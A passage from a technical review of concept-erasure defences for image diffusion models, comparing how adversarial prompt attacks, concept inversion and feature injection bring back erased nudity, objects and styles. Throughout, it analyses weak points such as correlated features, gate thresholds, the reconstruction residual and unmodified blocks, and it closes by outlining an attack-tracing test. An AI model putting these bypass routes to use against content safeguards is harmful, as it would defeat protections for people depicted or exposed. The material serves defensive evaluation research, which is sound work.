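| TraSCE | Guidance at each step | 1.75% | 16.60% | 3.97% | 0.70% |
| SAFREE | Mainly the prompt embedding | 46.31% | 36.40% | 40.82% | 10.56% |
| SDID | One layer of the denoiser | 93.68% | 34.20% | 69.54% | 30.99% |
| MACE | Weights of the denoiser | 0.70% | 0.50% | 2.72% | 2.82% |

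The Ring-A-Bell column averages results from three sets of 95 prompts, one each for prompts of 16, 38 and 77 tokens. Concept Steerers did worst on the shortest prompts (9.47%) and best on the longest (3.16%). The MMA-Diffusion set has 1,000 prompts. The P4D set has 151, which came from attacks on ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion.

These are good results for a method that doesn't change the generator's weights, but Kim and Ghadiyaram overstate them. They claim the best average robustness across the four sets, but Concept Steerers' average rate of 4.28% is higher than MACE's 1.68%. Concept Steerers does have the lowest rate among the run-time methods, and it follows ordinary prompts more closely than MACE, with an image-text match score of 30.8 on COCO captions compared with 28.7. The abstract's "improvement of 20.01%" also doesn't match the table, where the gap to SAFREE is 29.24 points.

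Kim and Ghadiyaram set the steering strength λ to −0.5 for ordinary I2P prompts and −0.7 for the adversarial sets. An operator can't know in advance which prompts are adversarial, and would have to use the stronger setting for every prompt. It isn't clear which setting produced the COCO score. Kim and Ghadiyaram also left out the SAE's TopK step in these experiments because it discarded information needed for the erasure. The tested steering vector could therefore draw on all 3,072 features instead of 32 per token.

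The method did much worse on violence. Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images, still classified 43.73% of the pictures from 750 Ring-A-Bell prompts as violent. The steering phrase for nudity lists nine related terms, while the one for violence contains only "violence" and "blood". A longer phrase might help, although violence takes more varied forms than nudity. The rate rose to 83.86% when the SAE was on the encoder's eighth layer instead of its tenth.

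### One attack name, two different tests

Kim and Ghadiyaram's UnlearnDiffAtk set most likely contains the prompts from which the attack starts its search, without any optimised tokens, although they describe it as 142 prompts from a white-box attack. The subset of I2P that UnlearnDiffAtk starts from also has 142 prompts. ESD failed on 15.49% of the prompts in Kim and Ghadiyaram's set, close to the 20.42% that Zhang and colleagues measured before any attack and far below the 76.05% they measured after it.

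Results for the same three weight-editing methods show how much the choice of prompts matters:

| Source | Likely origin of the prompts | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Optimised against each model | 76.05% | 79.58% | 66.90% |
| Moon and colleagues | Optimised against each model | 95.8% | 99.2% | 83.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | Reused | 27.18% | 50.49% | |
| Kim and Ghadiyaram | Reused, probably unoptimised | 15.49% | 9.86% | 2.82% |

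The second row comes from *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026). The third comes from Sun and colleagues, who calculate the rate relative to the unmodified generator's nude pictures, which makes it somewhat higher than a plain share of prompts. MACE's failure rate ranges from 2.82% to 83.1%, probably mostly because the prompts differ. The 2.11% for Concept Steerers is therefore comparable with the last row, but not with ItD's 12.61% or SAeUron's 1.40%.

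The same problem affects Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion when the defence is in the text encoder. Their published prompts match the target embeddings under the ordinary encoder. An attacker who knew about Concept Steerers could instead search for text whose embedding still matches the target after steering. This would need little new code, but Kim and Ghadiyaram did not try it.

### Overwriting activations with ActErase

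ActErase overwrites part of the denoiser's activations with stored values. It prepares the values as follows:

1. The language model GPT-4 writes ten captions that contain the unwanted concept and a harmless version of each.
2. The generator runs on both versions, while ActErase records the inputs to the denoiser's feed-forward layers, which process each position of the picture separately.
3. ActErase scores every entry by its activation and the weights attached to it. A mask M marks the entries that matter more for the unwanted caption than for the harmless one, provided that they pass a threshold.
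4. ActErase averages the harmless activations over the denoising steps and stores the result, x_avg.

During generation, it replaces the marked entries at every step, whatever the prompt:

x′ = M ⊙ x_avg + (1 − M) ⊙ x

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

Sun and colleagues report almost complete robustness to attacks meant to produce nudity. The attack success rate was 0.00% for MMA-Diffusion, between 0.00% and 1.15% for the three Ring-A-Bell sets, 0.06% for P4D and 0.00% for UnlearnDiffAtk. The average, which also includes ordinary I2P prompts, was 0.60%, compared with 1.27% for STEREO and 1.25% for TRCE, two fine-tuning methods.

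The MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell prompts came from the published sets. Sun and colleagues don't say where they got the other two sets, but their figures for UnlearnDiffAtk suggest that they reused existing prompts. Most of these figures are consistent with a total of about 100 nude pictures from the unmodified generator, close to the 99 that Kim and Ghadiyaram counted on their set of 142 prompts. Sun and colleagues also describe P4D as expanding seed prompts with a language model, but the attack uses gradients. The 0.06% must be an error, because a single success out of about 100 pictures would be 1%.

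Even so, ActErase clearly did better than ESD and UCE on the same prompts. Its score on COCO captions was 30.42, close to the unmodified generator's 31.38, so general image damage doesn't explain the result. However, raising the mask threshold from 0.01 to 0.02 lowered the failure rate on I2P from 1.9% to 0.69% but more than doubled FID, a measure of how much generated pictures differ from real photographs. When Sun and colleagues erased several kinds of harmful content at once, the generator almost stopped producing images of people.

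### Projecting out a subspace with CASE

Moon and colleagues provide the most varied attack results for this group of methods. Their method, CASE, projects out several directions at each cross-attention layer. It runs the generator on prompts that name the concept, records the layer's outputs during denoising and averages each over the picture. A singular value decomposition then finds the main directions in these averages, and CASE keeps enough of them to account for 95% of the variance. It repeats the procedure for concepts the generator should keep. If P_F is the projection onto the unwanted directions and P_R the projection onto the protected ones, the edit is

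E = I − P_F (I − P_R)

W_K′ = E W_K and W_V′ = E W_V

where W_K and W_V are the weights that turn the encoded prompt into the layer's keys and values. The edit removes the unwanted directions but leaves any vector in the protected subspace unchanged. CASE has no gate and is a permanent weight edit, so it belongs here as a test of how well fixed directions resist attacks.

The table shows how often each attack produced nudity. Noise-based probing keeps the prompt fixed and injects extra noise during denoising. CURE applies nearly the same formula as CASE but takes its directions from text embeddings. AdaVD projects the concept out of the cross-attention values at run time.

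| Defence | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | Concept inversion | Noise-based probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | 34.7% | 4.0% | 23.2% | 3.3% |
| MACE | 83.1% | 8.0% | 78.9% | 3.3% |
| SAFREE | 83.1% | 86.0% | 22.5% | 23.3% |
| CURE | 98.3% | 98.0% | 32.4% | 60.0% |
| AdaVD | 100.0% | 16.0% | 76.1% | 70.0% |
| ESD | 95.8% | 62.0% | 64.1% | 43.3% |

CASE ranks first against both prompt attacks, ties with MACE on noise-based probing and comes second to SAFREE on concept inversion. It leads by a wide margin under UnlearnDiffAtk, where the very high rates for the other methods suggest that the attack searched for prompts against each model separately. Because CASE doesn't change the text encoder, running MMA-Diffusion against the defended model would produce the same kind of prompts as the published set.

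Some of the samples seem to be small. The percentages are consistent with 118 prompts for UnlearnDiffAtk, 142 for concept inversion, 50 for MMA-Diffusion and 30 for noise-based probing. If those counts are right, SAFREE leads on concept inversion by one image, and CASE's 3.3% on noise-based probing is one success in 30, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%.

Concept inversion succeeded less often than UnlearnDiffAtk against every method in the table, despite its larger search space. This is probably because UnlearnDiffAtk normally gets up to 40 tries per prompt, while an inversion test usually generates one picture per prompt with a finished token. SAFREE's low rate of 22.5% needs particular caution because SAFREE works at run time. Pham and colleagues found that inversion fails against some run-time defences until the attacker includes the defence in the loss. If the search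 learned its token with SAFREE switched off, the result is weak evidence of how well SAFREE would resist an attacker who leaves it on during the search.

Moon and colleagues also ran 1,000 Ring-A-Bell prompts per concept. These prompts don't depend on the defended model, so the kind of test was the same for every method.

| Category | No defence | CASE | AdaVD | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 73.1% | 2.7% | 70.1% | 24.9% |
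| Artists' styles | 55.5% | 17.4% | 52.3% | 6.2% |
| Cartoon characters | 42.5% | 11.4% | 34.1% | 0.9% |
| Celebrities | 45.0% | 4.4% | 41.6% | 2.7% |

CASE was the most robust of the eight methods only on nudity. In each of the other three categories, at least four methods were more robust. Moon and colleagues rank CASE first in all four categories by a combined score that also rewards image quality and the preservation of other concepts. CASE preserves more than ESD in every category, so the ranking is a reasonable measure of overall usefulness, but it isn't a ranking of robustness. On nudity, CASE used no protected concepts, and its score for preserving related content was 40.2%, compared with 60.9% for the unmodified generator. CASE may be more robust on nudity partly because it removes more related content.

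For nudity, the success rate against CASE was 2.7% with Ring-A-Bell and 34.7% with UnlearnDiffAtk. The two attacks start from different prompts and allow different numbers of tries, so prompt optimisation may not explain the whole gap. Still, a defence that blocks nearly all reused prompts can fail on about a third of optimised ones. ActErase and Concept Steerers may have a similar weakness, despite the near-zero attack success rates for ActErase and the low ones for Concept Steerers.

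### CASteer and RASteer lack an optimised test

On the unoptimised I2P prompts, Gaintseva and colleagues counted 646 exposed body parts across the unmodified generator's pictures. With CASteer, they counted 12, or 7 when the method ignored negative components along the steering direction.

*RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) modifies CASteer's direction so that it damages other concepts less. The paper reports 13 exposed body parts with its method and 24 with CASteer, again on I2P. Neither paper's main experiments include an optimised attack, so the robustness of plain activation steering to adversarial prompts remains unknown.

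Even on unoptimised prompts, Gaintseva and colleagues report 18 exposed body parts for SAeUron, while Wu and colleagues report 372. Wu and colleagues ran every baseline with its default settings, which may not include SAeUron's special settings for nudity. The twentyfold difference between the two counts is much larger than any gap between the steering methods.

### What the results say about location

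Few of these results are comparable enough to test the dispute. The closest comparison across papers is between SAeUron, which intervenes in the denoiser, and ItD, which intervenes in the text encoder. Both use an SAE and were tested against UnlearnDiffAtk on nudity, and both papers list the same benchmark figures for AdvUnlearn and ESD. SAeUron's rate of 1.40% is far below ItD's 12.61%, which supports Cassano and colleagues' position. But the two tests probably used different prompts, and the methods also differ in how they choose features and when they intervene.

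In Kim and Ghadiyaram's results, steering the text encoder blocked nudity more reliably than steering the denoiser. Concept Steerers adds a fixed vector in the text encoder, while SDID adds one in the denoiser, and both were tested on the same prompts with the same detector. Concept Steerers let nudity through on 4.28% of prompts on average, compared with 57.10% for SDID. On Ring-A-Bell prompts, SDID did no better than no defence.

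Noise-based probing is the closest to the kind of attack Cassano and colleagues have in mind, because it disturbs the denoising process without changing the prompt. Under this attack, SAFREE, which works mainly on the prompt embedding, failed on 23.3% of the prompts, worse than CASE and MACE but better than ESD, CURE and AdaVD, all of which change the denoiser. So a text-level defence is not always weaker, even when the attack leaves the text alone.

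Where a method gets its directions seems to matter more than where it applies them. CASE and CURE both edit the key and value weights of the denoiser's cross-attention layers, but CURE derives its directions from text embeddings and CASE derives them from activations recorded during denoising. CASE was more robust in every attack test. The comparison is imperfect because CURE was already weak without an attack. On ordinary prompts, nudity appeared in 26.3% of CURE's pictures and 1.6% of CASE's.

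A separate experiment by Moon and colleagues supports this explanation. For each concept, they used six short prompts to build one set of directions from text embeddings and another from cross-attention activations. They then trained a simple classifier on each set and tested whether it recognised the concept in new, more varied prompts. The activation-based classifier recognised the concept in about five times as many prompts. Different wordings may produce more similar activations than text embeddings because the activations also depend on the emerging image, while the embeddings are fixed for a given prompt. The experiment covered styles, characters and celebrities but not adversarial prompts.

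AdaVD shows how a defence inside the denoiser can still depend on the text. The values it modifies come directly from the encoded prompt, and it adjusts its strength for each token by how closely the token resembles the target. On celebrities, it was perfect with ordinary prompts, at 0.0%, but Ring-A-Bell raised the rate to 41.6%, almost the 45.0% of an undefended generator. The most likely explanation is that adversarial tokens don't resemble the celebrity's name, so AdaVD barely acts on them. (Its 100% under UnlearnDiffAtk is less informative, because on nudity AdaVD didn't work even with ordinary prompts.)

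### Why a fixed direction holds or fails

A dense direction can cover features too weak or too general for an SAE method to select, as well as traces of the concept in the reconstruction residual. Steering could therefore still work against an attacker who avoids a few selected features. This may be why CASE, which removes several such directions at every cross-attention layer, withstood most of the attacks that tried to elicit nudity.

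A single steering direction covers only one mixture of features. Suppose a concept normally appears as 100 orthogonal features of equal strength, so that a unit-length steering direction gives each feature a weight of 0.1. Projecting out this direction removes the usual mixture completely. But if an adversarial prompt activates only one of the features, at a strength of 2, the activation's component along the steering direction is just 0.2. Projection then lowers that feature by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, to 1.98. If that feature alone is enough to produce the concept, the defence would have almost no effect.

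Some results on ordinary prompts suggest that this happens in practice. In Wu and colleagues' test of CASteer on I2P, detections of female breasts fell from 182 to 4, while detections of male genitalia went from 7 to 8. With ItD, the female count fell from 266 to 0 and the male count rose from 7 to 10. If the examples of "nudity" used to build a direction mostly show women, the direction may miss male nudity. However, the male counts are tiny, and Gaintseva and colleagues report that CASteer reduced detections of male genitalia from 10 to 1.

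A steering direction can also miss the concept in individual parts of a picture. Wu and colleagues measured how closely CASteer's direction for the video-game character Sonic aligned with activations from pictures of Sonic and Snoopy. At the default threshold, the gate missed 21% of the Sonic activations and wrongly responded to 65% of the Snoopy ones. RASteer removes much of what the direction shares with protected concepts, which improved both erasure and preservation with ordinary prompts. The change might still help an attacker, because it weakens suppression of the shared part of the concept. When Wu and colleagues removed the shared part of the direction completely, Snoopy stayed recognisable in some pictures after they tried to erase him.

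Each steering rule has its own weak point. Concept Steerers adds a fixed shift, which a prompt can outweigh by expressing the concept strongly enough. Ring-A-Bell could produce such prompts, since it already has a setting for how much of the concept to add. The need for a stronger λ on adversarial prompts is consistent with this explanation. Projection adapts to the input, so it doesn't have this weakness.

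CASteer reverses the component (β = 2). If it also acted on negative components, an activation with −3 along the concept direction would end up with +3, so the defence would add the concept. An adaptive attacker could look for prompts that produce such activations. CASteer avoids this by ignoring negative components, which may explain part of the difference between 7 and 12 detections. Raising β further does not reliably improve the defence. In Wu and colleagues' tests on I2P, detections reached a minimum of 4 at β = 3 and rose to 16 at β = 4.

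ActErase is harder to outweigh or evade because it always sets the marked entries to the same stored values, whatever the prompt. An attacker would therefore have to produce the concept through the unmarked entries. The reused prompts came from searches that were not designed to find prompts that do this, so ActErase's success against them does not show whether such prompts exist.

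## How generation can go around an ablated feature

Feature ablation moves an activation along a few chosen directions at one block of the denoiser and does not edit the rest of the computation. An erased object could therefore return through other features, selected features that stay below the gate, the reconstruction residual, neighbouring grid positions, or other blocks. Experiments with ordinary prompts demonstrate some of these routes, while others are only inferred from how the method works.

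### Concepts split over several features

An SAE may represent a horse with separate features for legs, manes and coats. Features for grass and fences may also be active, because grass and fences often appear with horses. Any of these features that the operator hasn't selected for ablation are correlated features, and ablation leaves them untouched.

An experiment by Cywiński and Deja suggests that objects have many correlated features. They used a simple classifier, which looks up the five most similar examples, to identify which of 20 objects was in a picture from the strengths of 40 features, two for each object. The highest-scoring features worked well, but 40 random features also did clearly better than guessing. The strengths came from the half of the computation that doesn't use the prompt, so the classifier couldn't pick up the object's name from them. If 40 random entries from a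 dictionary of 20,480 contain information about the object, ablating between 1 and 30 features is unlikely to remove all of it. But recognising an object from a feature is easier than drawing it, so a grass feature may help to identify a horse without being able to produce one.

In the same experiment, however, the single best feature for each style identified styles about as well as the whole dictionary did. This fits the attack results, in which SAeUron lost little accuracy on styles but a lot on objects.

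Cywiński and Deja's selection rule also excludes the 1% of features that are active most often, because ablating them would damage many pictures. Any of these features that help draw the target are therefore never ablated.

The best evidence that feature splitting matters comes from tests on nudity. SAEmnesia left far fewer exposed body parts with two features than with one, but its developers had also made the multiplier much stronger, which could also have reduced the count. Patch embedding replacement (PER) has no multiplier. When Cassano and colleagues applied it to the same features, the number of exposed body parts across 4,703 images fell from 27 with one feature to 7 with two. The second feature evidently responds to some nudity that the first doesn't. These tests used ordinary prompts, and an attacker would look for prompts that produce nudity neither feature responds to.

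Large negative multipliers may partly compensate for splitting. The dictionary has 20,480 directions in a space of 1,280 dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. If the directions of a selected feature A and a correlated feature B have a cosine similarity of 0.1, moving the activation 9.9 units away from A also moves it 0.99 units away from B. The same shift affects features of unrelated concepts whose directions overlap with A's.

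### Features that stay below the gate

An attacker could try to keep each selected feature just below the gate's threshold, which is that feature's average over the whole validation set, so that the features still combine to produce the object.

This leaves the attacker little room when a feature is specific to one object. The validation set has the same number of prompts for each of the 20 objects, so a feature active only on horses has an average over the whole set that is a twentieth of its average on horse pictures. The gate therefore ignores activations of at most 5% of the horse average. If ten objects, including horses, share a feature equally, the threshold rises to half of the horse average, so the gate lets through stronger activations of general features.

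TopK, which keeps only the 32 strongest features at each position, may leave a wider gap. If a horse feature has a raw strength of 0.8 at a position where 32 other features exceed 0.9, TopK sets the horse feature to zero and the gate stays closed. SAeUron adds the residual back, so the horse component continues to the next block at full strength. A prompt that fills the same region with other strong content might cause this. Both gaps follow from the formulas, but only measurements during an attack could show whether adversarial prompts trigger them.

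### The reconstruction residual

In Cywiński and Deja's training metrics, SAeUron's residual is 18% to 20% of the variance, but the share could be higher on unfamiliar prompts. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs at many blocks of Stable Diffusion v1.4, including the one where SAeUron erases objects. At that block, their SAEs explained 75% of the variance on held-out activations from the training scenes but only 45% on new scenes. SAeUron's SAEs probably generalise better because they are larger and had much more training data, but an optimised prompt looks nothing like the simple sentences in their training set.

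A large residual doesn't necessarily contain the concept, since it could be mostly fine texture or noise. But it can affect whether a concept appears. Shi and colleagues took a model from which UCE had erased cats, passed its activations through SAEs trained on the original model, and discarded the residual. Without any other change, cats returned in 16% to 34% of the images, depending on the SAE. The residual seems to have contained part of what UCE had done to suppress cats. This is the opposite of a concept leaking through the residual, and the experiment used edited weights, so it is still only an inference that concepts can get around SAeUron's ablation this way.

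### Neighbouring positions

Leakage through neighbouring positions is the best-documented way around an ablated feature on ordinary prompts. Cassano and colleagues used three sets of features to measure UA when PER overwrote only the marked positions and when it also overwrote their neighbours. They adapted G-SAE, a training method that uses concept labels, from language models to image generators.

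| Features | Marked positions only | Extended by one position | Extended by two |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 49.1% | 85.4% | 88.8% |
| SAEmnesia | 77.8% | 91.4% | 93.9% |
| G-SAE | 93.3% | 94.0% | 91.7% |

G-SAE's features needed almost no extension, unlike SAeUron's. The leak therefore depends on how much of the object the selected features detect, and better training can nearly eliminate it.

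A variant of PER that copies activations from the nearest unmarked position, rather than from random ones, supports the same conclusion. With SAEmnesia's feature, this change lowered UA from 77.8% to 59.5%. (The table labels both results as extended by one position, but elsewhere the paper gives 77.8% as the result without extension.) Cassano and colleagues conclude that a more varied source of replacements helps. A simpler explanation is that the nearest unmarked positions still contain parts of the object, so copying them puts the object back.

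SAeUron doesn't extend its ablation, yet it reached a UA of 87.2% in the same tests. Its strong multipliers probably make up for the missed positions, because later layers mix information between positions and a strongly reversed activation disturbs nearby positions. The many artifacts in SAeUron's images fit this explanation.

The G-SAE results are also evidence of leakage within the marked positions. Steering away from the concept at these positions gave a UA of 78.1%, while overwriting them gave 93.3%. Accuracy on other objects was about the same, so more general damage doesn't explain the gain. Steering leaves correlated features and the residual in place, either of which may have kept the object recognisable. The steering strength may also have been too low.

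These routes seem to matter less under attack. PER discards everything at the marked positions, but it didn't hold up much better than feature reversal against UnlearnDiffAtk, as it should have if adversarial prompts relied mainly on what ablation leaves there. Unless many of the successes are classifier errors, successful attacks on PER must work mostly through positions that the selected features don't detect or through other blocks. The attack searches for prompts against each defence separately, so prompts that defeat SAeUron could still use routes that PER closes.

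### Other blocks and early steps

Seven of the 16 cross-attention blocks in Stable Diffusion v1 come after the one where SAeUron erases objects, and each of them uses the prompt again. The U-Net also has shortcut connections that carry activations from its early layers to its late ones, bypassing the block that SAeUron modifies.

When Cywiński and Deja disabled the object block by passing its input straight through, damaged objects were still visible. The objects may have come from later blocks, which SAeUron can't control. But they may also have come from earlier blocks, whose contribution still passed through and which SAeUron can intercept, so the result doesn't quite prove that an object can bypass SAeUron.

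Shi and colleagues ranked 38 places in the denoiser by how strongly the original model's activations there respond to a concept, relative to their usual size. SAeUron's style block was among the top three in all 19 of their tests on painters' styles, and its nudity block was among the top three in all five tests on nudity. For objects, two earlier places most often ranked highest. SAeUron acts where the response is among the strongest for styles and nudity, the two kinds of concept on which it resists attacks well. This is only a correlation, and a strong response at one place doesn't mean the concept depends on it.

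SAeUron acts at every denoising step, but its features detect objects less reliably in the early ones. Cassano and colleagues found that the positions above the gate were scattered at first and concentrated on the object later. With SAEmnesia's feature, the unextended region was also smallest in the early steps. The early steps may be the most important for objects. In weight-edited models, Shi and colleagues tried to restore concepts by adding feature directions to the activations. Adding them only in the first 25 of 50 steps succeeded in 19% of cases on average, compared with 24% for all 50 steps and 9% for the last 25. In most of their tests on the style of the painter Seurat, however, the late steps mattered more.

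An object could thus take shape before SAeUron's features detect it reliably. The later steps would then have to remove something already in the picture. These papers report no experiment that tests this on an ablated model under attack.

### Concepts that the dictionary covers poorly

An operator can't ablate a concept if the dictionary has no suitable feature for it. For styles missing from the SAE's training data, Cywiński and Deja reached a UA of only 51%. Accuracy on the other styles was also lower, at 67.4%, compared with 99.2% when the erased style was in the training data. The selected features evidently matched the unfamiliar styles only loosely and overlapped with styles the generator was supposed to keep.

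Abstract harms are a more serious gap. On the full I2P benchmark, SAeUron barely lowered the overall share of inappropriate images. The share fell slightly for self-harm, shocking content and illegal activity, but rose from 44.2% to 45.4% for hate, from 37.5% to 40.7% for harassment and from 46.3% to 46.9% for violence. An attacker therefore hardly needs an adversarial prompt to get violent images despite SAeUron. Larger reductions are possible, since Receler, a fine-tuning method, reduced the overall share from 46.9% to 26.4% on the same benchmark.

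Cywiński and Deja also trained the SAEs only on activations from the half of the computation that uses the prompt, although SAeUron modifies both halves. The half without the prompt still represents the object, because it works on the same partly finished picture. The SAEs may fit its activations less well, although the classification experiment shows that their features contain information about objects in that half.

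### The cost of ablating more

An operator could narrow several of these gaps by ablating more features, but this would also degrade any other concepts that use those features. Cats and dogs, for example, share a head feature in the early steps. Leaving that feature alone while erasing dogs would preserve the generator's ability to draw cats, but would also let it lay out a dog's head.

Resisting an attacker would probably also require ablating features for fur, paws and snouts, which would damage images of bears, rabbits and horses. Other erasure methods also damage similar concepts, but an SAE at least lets the operator see which feature caused the damage.

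Erasing styles does much less damage to other content. Cywiński and Deja erased 49 of the 50 styles at once, repeating the test with three random choices of styles. Unlearning accuracy (UA) was 99.3%, while accuracy was still 96.7% for the remaining style and 95.0% for objects. With one feature per style and little overlap between them, the 49 ablations did almost no harm to the remaining style or to objects.

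Extending the affected region also reduces accuracy on other concepts. With PER on SAeUron's features, the first extra position lowered it from 95.6% to 81.1% for other objects and from 98.0% to 86.6% for styles.

Ordinary benchmarks give little guidance on how many features to ablate. Cywiński and Deja found that a wide range of feature counts and multipliers gave similar results for cats, dogs and towers. An operator who tunes on ordinary prompts therefore has no reason to choose a larger set of features, even if it would resist attacks better.

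### Restoring erased concepts with SAE-Audit

With SAE-Audit, Shi and colleagues strengthened a concept's features in models that had been edited to remove the concept, and checked whether it came back. They tested six weight-editing methods: UCE, MACE, SPEED, SDErasure and two versions of ESD. The 13 concepts were four objects, four painters' styles, four trademarked characters or logos, and nudity.

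For each combination of concept and method, the audit works as follows:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog on the same pavement. Keep the cases in which the original model draws the concept and the edited model doesn't.
2. Choose three places in the denoiser where the original model responds clearly to the concept, and train an SAE at each one on the original model's activations.
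3. Select the ten features at each place that are typical of the concept in the original model and respond less to it in the edited model.
4. Add a fixed combination of these 30 features to the edited model's activations at every step and position, then test the result on new scenes.

For the selection, let μ_N be the average difference in a feature's strength between prompts with and without the concept in the original model, and μ_E the same difference in the edited model. The score of a feature is A(1 − R), where

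A = |μ_N| / (standard deviation of the difference in the original model)

R = sign(μ_N) · μ_E / |μ_N|, limited to the range from 0 to 1

R measures how much of the original response persists. If a feature's difference is 0.8 in the original model, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and 0.2 in the edited one, then A is 2 and R is 0.25. The feature scores 1.5. (The original formulas add a tiny constant to the denominators.)

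The injection then changes an activation h to

h′ = h + α σ ⊙ (W_d π)

where π contains μ_N for the selected features and zero for all others, W_d contains the feature directions, σ restores the scale of each dimension, and α is the strength. The added vector is the same for every prompt.

Shi and colleagues planned to audit 78 combinations but could audit only 67. The other 11 had too few usable cases, mainly because the edited model still drew the concept. As a control, they injected the same values into randomly chosen features. They counted a concept as recovered if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than with the control and a paired statistical test confirmed the difference.

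Every audit used two rules for choosing the places. One rule selects places where the response is consistent across prompts, and the other selects places where it is large relative to the usual activation. The table includes recoveries under either rule, but the average success rates are for the relative-size rule, which worked better. The dense direction is the plain average difference between the original model's activations with and without the concept, scaled to the same length as the sparse injection.

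| Concepts | Combinations recovered | Selected features | Dense direction | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 21 of 23 | 68% | 20% | 4% |
| Painters' styles | 5 of 19 | 24% | 37% | 1% |
| Characters and logos | 9 of 20 | 17% | 4% | 1% |
| Nudity | 5 of 5 | 66% | 18% | 5% |

A few dozen features were therefore often enough to restore objects and nudity, but seldom styles or characters. All five recovered styles were Seurat's.

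The comparison with persisting features bears most directly on correlated features. Strengthening features that an edit had left alone rarely brought the concept back. Shi and colleagues repeated the audits under the consistency rule with the features that scored highest on A · R, which are typical of the concept but still respond to it after the edit. Injecting these succeeded in 4% of cases on average, compared with 22% for the suppressed features and 2% for random ones. It recovered 3 of the 67 combinations, compared with 22 for the suppressed features.

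This is mild evidence that correlated features cannot easily replace the ablated ones. However, the persisting features were already active in the edited model, and the injection only strengthened them in a fixed ratio, while an attacker can search for a better combination.

Shi and colleagues also injected features selected with a version of SAeUron's scoring method. The average success rate under the relative-size rule was 35%, close to the 40% of their own method. On cats erased with UCE, with the same strength for both, SAeUron's selection produced 21 successes in 48 images and theirs produced 8. These results show that the features SAeUron chooses can help to draw the object, but they don't rule out that other features can too.

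### How real the recoveries are

The detectors sometimes count an image as a success when the injection has restored only part of what was lost. Under the relative-size rule, the injection restored bicycles in every test image, but the bicycle frames filled the picture, and only 1% of the images still showed the person in the prompt. Of the 40 recovered combinations, 31 also kept the scene, according to a measure of image similarity. For Seurat, the injection mostly restored the dots. When the classifier could also answer "a pointillist painting", the success rate against one version of ESD fell from 94% to 19%, while the rate for the original model's own Seurat pictures fell only from 88% to 75%.

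Human ratings were more encouraging for cats erased with UCE. Raters recognised a cat in 12 of 20 images with the injection and in 2 of 20 with random features. In 10 of the 20 images with the injection, the rest of the scene also matched the prompt.

Shi and colleagues describe the main results as exploratory because they had seen some test results before settling the method and used the same test scenes for both rules. In a new test with everything fixed in advance, the injection restored cats in 7 of 48 images, compared with 0 for random features and 21 for the original model. The effect is real, but the 14.6-point gain over random features is below the 20-point margin that counted as recovery in the main experiment.

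### Monet and the limits of a sparse selection

The sparse injection never restored Monet's style under either rule against any of the six methods, but the dense direction did. Against one version of ESD, the classifier recognised Monet in 88% of the images with the dense direction and in none with the selected features. The dense direction also restored some of the Van Gogh and Kirchner pictures that the selected features did not.

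This is probably because these styles are spread over more than 30 features, so a sparse selection misses much of each style, while a dense direction includes all of it. SAeUron needs only one feature for each of UnlearnCanvas's photo-filter styles, but real painters' styles may be harder to ablate.

The 88% figure warrants some caution because the classifier recognised Monet in only 47% of the original model's pictures. The injection apparently exaggerated whatever the classifier detects. The images had Monet's brushwork but not his composition.

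Attacks with more freedom than the sparse injection usually did better. With the consistency rule, the sparse injection had an average success rate of 21%. Concept inversion, which used 25 example pictures for each combination, averaged 66% and beat this version in 58 of the 67 audits. UnlearnDiffAtk, which used about 400 iterations per image, averaged 42% and beat it in 49. With the relative-size rule, the sparse injection averaged 40%, almost the same as UnlearnDiffAtk. Neither concept inversion nor UnlearnDiffAtk restored Monet.

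Both attacks brought back concepts that the sparse injection under the consistency rule had missed, including Pikachu and Van Gogh. An audit that fails to recover a concept therefore doesn't show that the concept is gone. Even random variation in sampling can work. Trying 24 sampler settings and keeping the best image succeeded in 39% of cases, compared with 4% for a single try.

### From edited weights to ablated features

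SAE-Audit provides only limited evidence about feature ablation because Shi and colleagues audited models with edited weights and never tested one protected by SAeUron. Their injections also carry information from the original model, so when a cat reappears, the injection may have supplied it.

They tested this possibility by adding an earlier version of the cat direction to prompts that didn't mention cats. On 40 prompts for dogs, a detector found a cat in 29 images, compared with 3 when random features were added instead. On 40 prompts for trucks, it found a cat in 5 images, compared with none. The direction can therefore introduce an unrequested cat, most easily when the prompt already describes a similar animal. Only 20 of the 40 dog images still contained a dog, which again shows how closely the two animals overlap.

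This limit would matter less in an audit of SAeUron, since SAeUron suppresses the concept at run time and leaves it in the weights. Researchers could treat the generator with SAeUron switched on as the edited model and the generator with it switched off as the original. They could then inject concept features at blocks that SAeUron doesn't modify. If the object returned much more often than when they injected random features, that would show that other blocks can override the ablation.

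An existing experiment indirectly supports this possibility. Shi and colleagues replaced the edited model's activations at three places with the original model's, at every step. This restored cats in about 90% of images. It never restored nudity in the version of ESD that leaves cross-attention unchanged, although fine-tuning with the original model as a guide restored it in 76%. In that model, the rest of the denoiser prevented nudity despite the original activations at three places. With SAeUron, the rest of the denoiser is unmodified and can still generate the concept, so it might similarly overcome a change at one place.

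### A test that follows the attack

A direct test would record which features are active when an attack on an ablated model succeeds. The papers on SAeUron, PER and SAE-Audit report no such record. The test needs little beyond SAeUron's published code and an existing attack:

1. Run UnlearnDiffAtk and concept inversion against SAeUron with gradients passing through the SAE. Keep the inputs that produce the object from several new starting points, and have people confirm that it is really there.
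2. Generate each picture again and save, for every step and position, the feature strengths before and after TopK, the state of the gate and the residual.
3. Save the same data for attacks that failed and for ordinary prompts with the ablation switched off.
4. Repeat each successful generation with one route closed at a time, keeping the input and the starting noise the same, and count how often the object disappears.

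Each route should leave a different record:

| Route | Expected record in a successful attack | Change that should remove the object |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated features | Selected features above the gate, other features typical of the object also strong | Ablate the other features too |
| Gate | Selected features active but below the threshold | Lower the threshold to zero |
| TopK | Selected features strong before TopK and zero after it | Ablate them before TopK |
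| Residual | A classifier can recognise the object from the residual | Remove the concept's dense direction from the residual |
| Neighbouring positions | Gate open on part of the object and closed around it | Extend the ablation outwards |
| Other blocks | Little trace of the object in the block's output | Ablate at further blocks |

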